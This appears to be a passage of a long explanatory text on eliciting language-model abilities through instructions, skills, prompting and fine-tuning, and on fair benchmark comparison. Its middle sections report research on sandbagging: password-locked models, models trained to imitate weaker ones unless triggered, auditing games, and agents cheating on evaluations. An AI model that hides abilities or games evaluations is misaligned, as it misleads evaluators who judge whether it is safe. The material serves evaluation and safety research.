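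How the file reaches the agent may matter too. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares giving the agent the full file from the start with giving it a hint about where to look things up. In most of its projects, the second approach draws on a broader set of documents than the file, so the two differ in content as well as method.

### Skills that an agent loads when it needs them

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and examples, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. Unlike an AGENTS.md file, a skill needn't take up space in every request. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on 87 tasks across eight fields. The tasks included detecting network intrusions and analysing company filings. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness (the software around the model) on each task, three times with the skills and three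 times without.

Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest success rate with skills, 67.3%, up from 51.5% without them. Success rates rose by 28.8 points on natural science tasks and 11.6 points on software engineering tasks. The smaller gain in software engineering fits the AGENTS.md results, since models have already learned a lot about ordinary programming and instructions add less.

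The gain from skills also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same without skills in two harnesses (43.0% and 42.1%), but with skills it reached 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

Longer instructions weren't better. Compact and standard-length skills added 19 to 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed confident but wrong advice.

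Li and colleagues also list 13 tasks on which success rates were lower with the human-written skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, but each task had 54 runs per condition, so that is only four fewer successes and could be chance. Their reading of the transcripts is better evidence of harm, because they found that in some cases the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced an approach that already worked.

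The average gain of 16.6 points is probably larger than most users would see. The organisers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which pushes the average up. They also paired each task with relevant skills, whereas a real agent has to choose from whatever its user has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a test of that situation, with skills chosen automatically from a library and the agent's memory of earlier work switched on and off.

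SkillsBench scores need to be reported with the benchmark's version. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that only 79 of its 87 tasks are among the 86 in an earlier snapshot, and that some of those 79 have changed, so results from different papers aren't directly comparable.

### What these tests leave out

Most of these tests start with a new chat, but the claims handler may send her model fifty messages in one chat, leaving her rules far from the latest question. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer contexts make it harder for models to keep to system instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of realistic instructions for agents, found that compliance generally fell as the instructions grew longer or contained more rules, and advises splitting long ones up. A score from a single short request will therefore tend to overstate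 how reliably her model follows her rules late in a long chat.

Conflicts between a user's rule and her message are harder to mark. If she has set a 150-word limit but asks for a full explanation and gets 400 words, a program that enforces the limit will record a failure, though she may be pleased. Vasileva included 444 prompts with rules that can't all be followed, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including "telephone". These prompts can show which rule a model drops, but not which one the user would want it to drop.

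Following a rule is different from pleasing a user. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether a program could detect broken instructions, using an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers. The dataset proved unreliable for this because the preferred answers had not necessarily followed the instructions. A model can also obey every rule and still produce an answer that nobody wants to send.

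Averages over many people hide opposing preferences. Suppose the claims handler prefers short answers in 38 of the 52 cases where she has a preference, and a colleague in the legal department prefers long ones in 38 of 52. Their pooled preferences split 52 to 52, and a benchmark would show no effect from the instruction.

### The same requests, with and without

She can test her instructions using the paired design that Li and colleagues used for skills. She takes 60 requests from the past month and runs each in a new chat twice, once with her instructions and once without, on the same model. A colleague shuffles each pair and hides which answer is which. She picks the answer she would rather use, or neither. The colleague, who doesn't see her choices, checks whether each answer is correct. Suppose these are the results:

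| | With instructions | Without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on which she prefers the answer | 38 | 14 | 8 |
| Correct answers out of 60 | 51 | 51 | |

If the instructions made no difference to her, a split as uneven as 38 to 14 would arise by chance less than once in 500 tests. She has good reason to keep them, although a benchmark that scored only correctness would have shown no benefit.

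Equal accuracy on 60 requests doesn't show that the instructions are harmless. If three answers went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the instructions could still be doing real harm. A benchmark is useful here because the company can add her five rules to its sorting prompt and rerun its 500 test letters, which would narrow the margin to about 3 points. This would test only letter sorting, but she could never collect that many marked answers herself.

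Even with the labels hidden, she will recognise a short answer that opens with the conclusion, and she may favour it simply because she wrote the rule. A second measure can help, such as how many words she changes in each draft before sending it.

She can also learn from the 14 requests where she preferred the answer without instructions. If most were summaries of long reports, she might apply the word limit only to replies to customers. She should then test the revised instructions on new requests. To find out which rules matter, she can remove them one at a time and compare again.

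### Which limits a benchmark can show

A benchmark can measure how many rules a model can follow if it specifies the kind of rule and the standard of success. GPT-5.5 can follow thousands of rules if each asks for a word and a few missing words are acceptable, but only about six of Vasileva's kinds if it must follow all of them at least half the time. A benchmark can also detect interference, where instructions lower the success rate on a task with known answers, and measure the extra money and time they require. These results go out of date quickly, as Arize's rerun of IFScale shows, but anyone can repeat the measurements.

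No benchmark can measure how useful the instructions are to a particular person, because that depends partly on the person's own judgement. The claims handler can tell that rewriting has stopped helping when she compares the latest version with the previous one on new requests and no longer prefers it. Even then, she has found a plateau only for herself and that model, and she may need to repeat the comparison when either changes.

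## Does fine-tuning bring out ability that prompting misses?

With the insurance company's best prompt, the model sorted 68% of the test letters correctly, and after fine-tuning on a few thousand other letters it sorted 81%. Evaluators use fine-tuning to check prompting results because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the right words. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces the answers in the examples, so it can bring out behaviour that no prompt tried had triggered. If a little training raises the score far above the best prompt's, the plateau in prompting scores wasn't the model's limit.

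But training can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions that help to separate the two cases. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would make it do so, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, however little training they need. So even if the 81% came from something already in the weights, that wouldn't prove that a prompt could reach the same score.

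Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters more when people can only prompt the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so an evaluator worried about misuse needs the score after fine-tuning either way. If people can only type text, the relevant limit is the best score prompting can reach, and a score that depends on newly taught skills may overstate it.

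### Controls on what training can teach

Suppose the company trains a copy of its model on only twelve letters, one from each category, and the score rises from 62% to 78%. A model that doesn't understand insurance couldn't learn it from twelve letters, so most of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had. But the model could have learned a narrow rule from the letters. If many of the errors involve neighbours' burst pipes, training on one letter about a burst pipe might correct them all.

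The staff could also train the model on material from elsewhere, such as emails that a travel agency has sorted into its own categories. The emails contain nothing about the insurer's filing habits, so an improvement on the insurance letters couldn't come from learning those habits.

Another control is to give the same twelve letters to a weaker model that the staff are confident can't do the job. If its score also rises by sixteen points, both models are probably learning something from the letters, or just picking up the right answer format. If it barely improves, the stronger model's gain is more likely to come from ability it already had. The comparison can still mislead, because a stronger model may learn more from the same examples.

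These controls help to interpret a gain. If training doesn't raise the score, the examples may have been poor or the training settings wrong, so a trained score, like a prompted score, is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Evaluators usually can't check these interpretations, because they don't know what the model can do apart from what their tests show. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves, as in the password-locked models that METR suggests for testing a search. Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. Researchers know from the score with the password that the ability is there, so they can measure how much of it a method recovers without the password. The set-up simulates sandbagging, which can come from training or be the model's own choice.

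Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about seven billion weights on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions and tested them on other problems. On the three tasks with long answers, one worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred examples. They suggest that a long answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

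One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this is good evidence that training revealed an existing ability. Tests across subjects also support this. In maths, training on one group of topics or one level of difficulty restored scores on all the others as fully as training on a mixture did. Training on one ability could even unlock another with a different password. But training on a subject outside the lock did little to unlock the subjects inside it. So the company's model could still have a hidden ability to sort letters even if training on the travel agency's emails didn't help.

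The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got them wrong, the trained models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many examples they received. Evaluators would face this problem with a model that is better at a task than anyone who could write the examples.

If nobody can write good solutions but a program can mark attempts, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successful attempts. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and explaining code, but it took up to 32,000 marked attempts, whereas one worked solution had often been enough. The method did much worse on maths because the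 locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few maths problems that there was little to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly installed the locks by fine-tuning, which might make them easy to remove by fine-tuning. They therefore also trained some very small networks from scratch with the lock in place, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. The models also differed from real cases because the researchers had trained them to do well on the same tasks when given the password. An ability that a model had not been trained to use in this way could be harder to bring out.

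### Where prompting did better than training

In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues ran a similar experiment called the Elicitation Game, which included models with a lock designed to be harder to undo. They tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering (adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs). On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting with worked examples or the opening words of the answer recovered much of the hidden ability, and combining methods helped. On programming problems with the tougher lock, only fine-tuning worked. Steering was ineffective. Hofstätter and colleagues advise evaluators to fine-tune if they can and to combine prompting methods if they can't.

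Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, which reused the locked models from the Elicitation Game. On the two models with ordinary password locks, prompts with five examples scored 57.8% and 51.4%, while fine-tuning all the weights scored 28.2% and 17.8%. On one of the two models with the tougher lock, fine-tuning scored 58.4%, prompts with five examples scored 26.8%, and supplying the opening words of the response scored 60.8%. The other model stayed below 35% with all the standard methods.

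The choice of training examples may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues took their examples from MMLU, a general benchmark, while Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on more specialised questions. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training outside the locked subject does little to unlock a model.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that had no lock but were prompted to underperform. The table shows MMLU scores, with the fine-tuning figures averaged over five runs.

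| Model | Told to underperform | Five examples added | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

(For Llama, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, a cheaper method known as LoRA.)

Worked examples alone recovered more of Qwen's ability than training did, but almost none of Llama's. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 19 points across Qwen's five runs, so a single run could easily have come out at 45% or 80%. Little improvement after one fine-tuning run is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no more ability to bring out.

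When told to underperform on ARC-Challenge, the school science questions, Llama got 6.5% right, its lowest score. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. A model can hardly do that much worse than guessing unless it can recognise many of the right answers and avoid them, so even without any training, the score suggests ability that Llama wasn't showing.

Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains a few selected parts of the network, gave steadier results than fine-tuning and usually scored higher. It first compares the model's internal activity when it performs as well as it can and when it underperforms, and evaluators may not know how to produce both conditions in an unfamiliar model.

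### Five models and one audit team

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could identify such models without being told. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. One team trained two models to underperform, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a trigger. The team also prepared three models that did not hide ability, and gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the evaluators.

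The second team had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first round it had 160 person-hours but couldn't train anything. It relied mainly on prompting, using worked examples and sixteen system prompts that included Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for suspicious jumps in scores. Many prompts raised the honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The team classified only one of the five models correctly and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

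In the second round the team had another 80 hours and could train the models on solutions written by Claude, a stronger model. Training on a single solution raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the team identified Cedar. But the team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking puzzles, and training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking. The team dropped its correct first-round suspicion of Oak and finished with two correct out of five.

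After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking puzzle, and its score on the puzzles rose by about 35 points, compared with only 13 from the trigger. The rest of the gain may have been new learning, for example about how to use the tools, or ability that the trigger hadn't brought out. Cedar also always scored higher after training than with the trigger. So even when researchers hide an ability themselves, the score with the trigger is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

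Training on a single example also raised some honest models' scores. One gained 10 points on the graduate science questions in GPQA. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team knew to be honest, gained 10 points on a reasoning test, and gained the same amount when the example came from a coding benchmark instead. Keeping the training small and taking the examples from elsewhere therefore didn't reliably distinguish hidden ability from ordinary improvement.

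Some of these gains are probably luck, because the team saved the model at several stages of training and kept the one with the biggest gain on the evaluation itself. If ten equally good versions answered the 198 GPQA questions, and for any two of them, one was right and the other wrong on 30% of the questions, the highest score would be about four points too high.

Tic-tac-toe is a clear case of teaching. The models played against a program that always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the example. One example brought most models close to 100%, but this is weak evidence of how well they could play before.

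The study had only one evaluating team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, so it can't show how often evaluators would catch a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that planted cases may be easier to unlock than real ones. A model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might do well on tasks that look like training and keep underperforming elsewhere. But planted cases can also be harder to detect, because those models don't have to reason in writing about when to fail. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

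### Medprompt against a medical specialist

These experiments start with a model that has hidden abilities. A company choosing between prompting and fine-tuning for an ordinary task usually has no reason to suspect hidden abilities, and wants to know which method will score higher for the same effort.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-cited comparison on medical exams. It compared GPT-4 using Medprompt with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medical questions and which had the best published scores on several medical benchmarks in 2023.

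| Benchmark | Questions | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, five fixed examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 86.5% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.8% | 75.2% | 82.0% |

GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine tests and tied on professional medicine, although the Medprompt paper claims a win on all nine. It led by a single question on PubMedQA, but its leads on the other two tests in the table are too large to be chance.

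Overfitting to the test questions is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers set aside 20% of each benchmark and didn't look at it while developing the method. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest.

The comparison still can't show that prompting beats fine-tuning, because Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 used different base models. Nobody in the study fine-tuned GPT-4 or used Medprompt with the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2's scores also came partly from prompting. Its developers used clinician-written examples and up to 44 model calls per question, and they reported the best of several approaches on each benchmark.

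Medprompt also used the labelled training data. Before the test, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning for every training question, and the software kept the explanations that led to the right answer. For each test question, the software then added the five most similar training questions and their explanations to the prompt. Med-PaLM 2 had instead been fine-tuned on such data.

The researchers roughly estimate that Medprompt's majority vote over five answers added about 2.2 points on MedQA, so a single answer would have scored about 88%, still above the specialist model. This result refutes the assumption that a general model needs specialist training to match a specialist on these exams. o1-preview later beat Medprompt's MedQA score with a simple prompt, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

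### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison, testing their prompt optimiser GEPA against reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3 8B. Both methods used the same training, development and test questions, and the same software to run the model. GEPA rewrote the prompts, while reinforcement learning changed the model's weights and left the prompts unchanged.

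| Benchmark | Training examples | Starting prompt | GEPA | Reinforcement learning | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 150 | 42.3% | 62.3% | 43.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 150 | 35.3% | 52.3% | 38.7% | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 111 | 80.8% | 91.9% | 86.7% | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 150 | 36.9% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 120 | 48.7% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 45 | 27.3% | 32.0% | 38.0% | 1,839 |

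Reinforcement learning had 24,000 attempts on every benchmark, between 3 and 13 times as many as GEPA. The abstract's figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts for GEPA counts only those it had made on IFBench when it found its final prompt. GEPA made roughly 2,900 more before it stopped, and a user wouldn't have known when it found that prompt that no later one would be better.

GEPA averaged 54.9% and reinforcement learning 48.9%, but most of the difference comes from two benchmarks, HotpotQA and HoVer (which requires finding the documents that bear on a claim). On both, GEPA received a written list of the documents the model had failed to find, while reinforcement learning received only a score. The 0.7-point gap on LiveBench-Math amounts to about one question. Reinforcement learning led on AIME by 9 correct answers out of 150, but these covered only 30 different problems, so the lead could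 be chance.

The comparison gave both sides the same examples, but it gave GEPA more information about each mistake. GEPA is partly designed to use that information, since a prompt optimiser can learn from an explanation and this form of reinforcement learning can't. But a company that marks answers only as right or wrong shouldn't expect the lead GEPA had on HotpotQA.

The number of examples also favoured prompting. With 24,000 attempts at 45 AIME problems, the model trained on each problem more than 500 times, and it may have learned those problems better than the skill behind them. Agrawal and colleagues note that other reinforcement learning projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. To save money, they mostly trained a small set of added weights, but a test that changed all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer showed a similar gap. They tried several training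 settings by hand, which is less systematic than GEPA's search.

Cost can determine whether people choose prompting or fine-tuning, regardless of which is more accurate. GEPA's runs on the commercial model GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six benchmarks. Many users can't change the weights of the strongest commercial models, so prompting may be their only option.

### Giving both methods the same letters

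By these standards, the insurance company's comparison wasn't like for like, because the prompt search used one batch of letters and fine-tuning used a few thousand others. The staff could borrow a technique from Medprompt to use those thousands in prompting too. For each letter to be classified, software would find the five most similar letters among them and add these to the prompt with their categories. If this scored 79%, most of fine-tuning's 13-point advantage would have come from the extra letters, not from changing the weights. But the prompt would change with each letter, so the result wouldn't show that one fixed prompt could do as well.

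Prompting is most likely to work better than fine-tuning when the company has a few dozen or a few hundred examples, someone can explain each failure, and the model lacks a procedure that can be written down, such as the rule about burst pipes. Fine-tuning has the better chance when the company has thousands of examples of habits that nobody has managed to write down. It can also reach an ability that earlier training has blocked. No prompt the auditors tried in 160 hours exposed Cedar, but one worked example did.

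The company can use both fine-tuning and prompt optimisation, as Med-PaLM 2 did. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) subtitled their paper on the two methods "Two Great Steps that Work Better Together". To see what each adds, the staff can test the original and fine-tuned models on the same letters, each with the plain prompt and the best prompt. Suppose the original model scores 62% with the plain prompt and 68% with the best one, and the fine-tuned model scores 81% and 82%. The best prompt adds six points before fine-tuning and one point after it, so fine-tuning has probably taught the model most of what the prompt told it. But the staff found that prompt by searching on the original model, and a new search on the fine-tuned one might find a prompt that adds more.

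## What counts as a fair test of elicitation?

Giving prompting and fine-tuning the same letters made the insurance company's comparison fairer. Comparing two models fairly is harder because people use "fair" to mean either equal conditions or equal effort. The company could send both models the same prompt through the same software, or its staff could spend a week with each model looking for the prompt and settings that suit it.

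A test under equal conditions shows which model does better when nobody adapts anything to it, which suits a company that will write one prompt and swap models often. For a company that will pick one model and keep it, a test with equal effort is more suitable because it shows which model does better once somebody has worked on it. The two tests can produce different winners, as they did on several benchmarks in the Stanford study of HELM scores.

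The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators always mark every model's answers in the same way. How strictly they standardise the prompts and settings, however, should depend on what they want to learn, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

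Equal effort is also hard to define. A week of staff time, a thousand test runs and a thousand dollars may each favour a different model, and the staff may know one model better than the other. METR had this problem when it compared agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it acknowledges may have exaggerated the gap between the two.

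### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at launch in September 2026 with two harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that each developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows scores at six levels of reasoning effort, with costs rounded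 to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

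The adapter scored higher for less money at every level. Its scores are so close to 100% that we can't tell from them whether more reasoning helps, while scores with the Standard harness rise a lot from low effort upwards. Oddly, the Standard harness's score fell from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so we can't tell whether that drop was chance.

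OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already given a likely reason for the gap between the harnesses. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens.

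ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what counts as part of the model. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games through a plain interface and decide for itself what to write down. It also wants to compare different developers' models under the same conditions. OpenAI says it trains and sells its models with memory features switched on, so a test without them doesn't match real use. ARC Prize's comparison of models with people strengthens OpenAI's case, because people remember what they were thinking between moves.

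Scores from different harnesses can both be valid, but they answer different questions, so comparing them directly is misleading. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, admits that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under equal conditions, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge jump.

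There is no comparison as clean for equal effort. The closest figure for Sol is OpenAI's own 38.3%, which comes from the public games, and ARC Prize considers those harder than the semi-private games on which it tested Astra. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If other models do as well once they have the right harness, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank them by equal effort.

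A harness can also raise scores by building in solutions to particular tasks instead of drawing out the model's ability. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game researchers had hand-built a harness for, and 0% on a game the harness wasn't made for. Keeping reasoning and compacting the history are general features, so they carry less of this risk than a harness written for one game, but only tests on unfamiliar games can confirm that.

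### Does context management count as prompting?

Every move in an ARC-AGI-3 game is a new request, and all the text in that request is part of the prompt. A harness that drops old messages therefore changes the prompt, and in this sense the gap of 36 to 37 points between Astra's best scores is largely an effect of prompting.

But nobody rewrote an instruction to get it. The software assembled each request by a rule, mostly from the model's own earlier output, including hidden reasoning that developers can't read or edit. In the notation used earlier, P is now a set of rules for turning the history so far into the next text, rather than a set of texts. This set is much larger, and its ceiling can't be lower because it includes the rule "always send this fixed text" for each of the original texts.

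Part of context management is prompting even in the narrow sense. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which studies how compaction loses side constraints, tested six ways of shortening a long history. In four of them, a language model wrote the summary by following a compaction prompt, either Anthropic's default or the one used in OpenClaw, an agent framework. A developer could tune that prompt with GEPA like any other. Compaction also matters to the claims handler with five saved rules, because the summary has to include a limit she typed early in a long chat.

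Chatbot users can't change how the chatbot manages the conversation, so for them it is a fixed condition. But developers can turn on retained reasoning with a setting, so a test of what they can achieve should include it. A claim about the limits of prompting should state which case it assumes, because on ARC-AGI-3 the way the conversation was managed made more difference than all levels of reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter combined.

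### The AI Security Institute's checklist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. It cares more that elicitation effort is sufficient than that it is equal, because a score that is too low could make a dangerous model look safe. In July 2025 it published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which summarises a checklist that its teams had begun to share.

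Before an experiment, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot. They use separate data for tuning and scoring. During the search, they fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the known prompting techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning. Afterwards, they report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed attempts. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that will change.

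The International Network's guide, which refers to AISI's protocol for details, sets out how to split the tasks. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and keep 20 to 30% for a single final score. The guide describes tuning on the final-score tasks as among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect. That record would show how many prompts someone tried, which is needed to estimate how much of the best prompt's lead is luck.

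The percentages are a rule of thumb, as the guide acknowledges, and they allocate more data to finding a good prompt than to measuring its performance. If the insurance company had 1,000 labelled letters and kept 250 for the final score, a result of 68% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Showing that further searching no longer improves the prompt requires a larger share for the final test.

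AISI has since begun analysing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, and explained why in October 2025. In 2026 it made a larger change, to how much computing an agent may use.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines are meant to produce a score that shows what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all that work. The evaluator must therefore judge which failures somebody could easily fix.

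An evaluator begins with basic elicitation. The model needs a command line, room to reason, a way to handle tasks longer than its context (the text it can take in at once), and some fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools. The evaluator then runs the agent on a development suite and sorts its failures into three kinds.

Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, as when a bug cuts off the end of the instructions or the agent submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have a fix that would help on this task but may hurt on others, as when an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

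The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures and makes an honest attempt to fix the real ones. Under METR's stopping rule, this work is done when the evaluator has addressed every major type of failure, or has addressed the five most important and finds new types emerging. The agent then attempts the test suite, where real failures count against it. If a spurious failure occurs, the evaluator fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check that the evaluator classified each counted failure correctly.

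This procedure is meant to err on the high side. METR says that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat must not lower the total score, since that would suggest someone is gaming the evaluation. For a company comparing prompts, the same procedure introduces error. Suppose every letter had a 68% chance of being sorted correctly on each attempt, and the staff wrongly judged 40 of the 160 failures to be spurious and reran them. About 27 would succeed, and the score would rise from 68% to 73% although nothing had improved. The staff can avoid this by fixing the bug and rerunning all 500 letters.

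Which failures count as real also depends on which fixes the evaluator knows about. METR gives difficulty compressing a long task into the available context as an example of a real failure. Sol's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 looked similar, and two settings removed much of it. The low scores puzzled OpenAI's own staff until they read the transcripts, so an outside evaluator might well have recorded the scores as a limit of the model.

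METR wrote the guidelines before it had carried out a full evaluation using them, and its later work has had to deal more with scores that are too high. Under the guidelines, evaluators should read every failed test run, but when METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the successful runs needed as much attention because many involved cheating. METR has also written a template for developers' own safety policies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice.

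### How much elicitation added in 2024

METR also measured how much elicitation improved performance, using versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its agents attempted 195 tasks in twelve families, such as fixing a broken server, cloning a simple game and answering hard questions with web access.

The base version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). By June 2023, OpenAI's post-training (the further training that turns such a model into an assistant) had raised this to 30% (±6 points). METR got a gain of about the same size by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

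METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It adjusted the prompts, added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and had a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, again with a margin of six points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

METR took this as tentative evidence that it isn't easy to make a competently trained model dramatically more capable, though it expected there was still substantial room for improvement. If the two margins of error were independent, the true improvement could be anything from nothing to about 16 points. The 25-point gain from post-training may also be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the raw model and had chosen some tasks partly because they were within reach of similar agents.

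The 8 points don't measure prompting alone, since the tools and the second model contributed. A separate result is better evidence about prompts and harnesses. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent on the same model. So in 2024 it was easier to lose points with a poor set-up than to gain them with an elaborate one, which fits what happened to Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

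### When the budget runs out first

METR tested agents built on 2023 models with 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by then. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, gave newer models up to 100 million. The table shows the average gain on five benchmarks when the budget rose above the highest level that published tests typically use.

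| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

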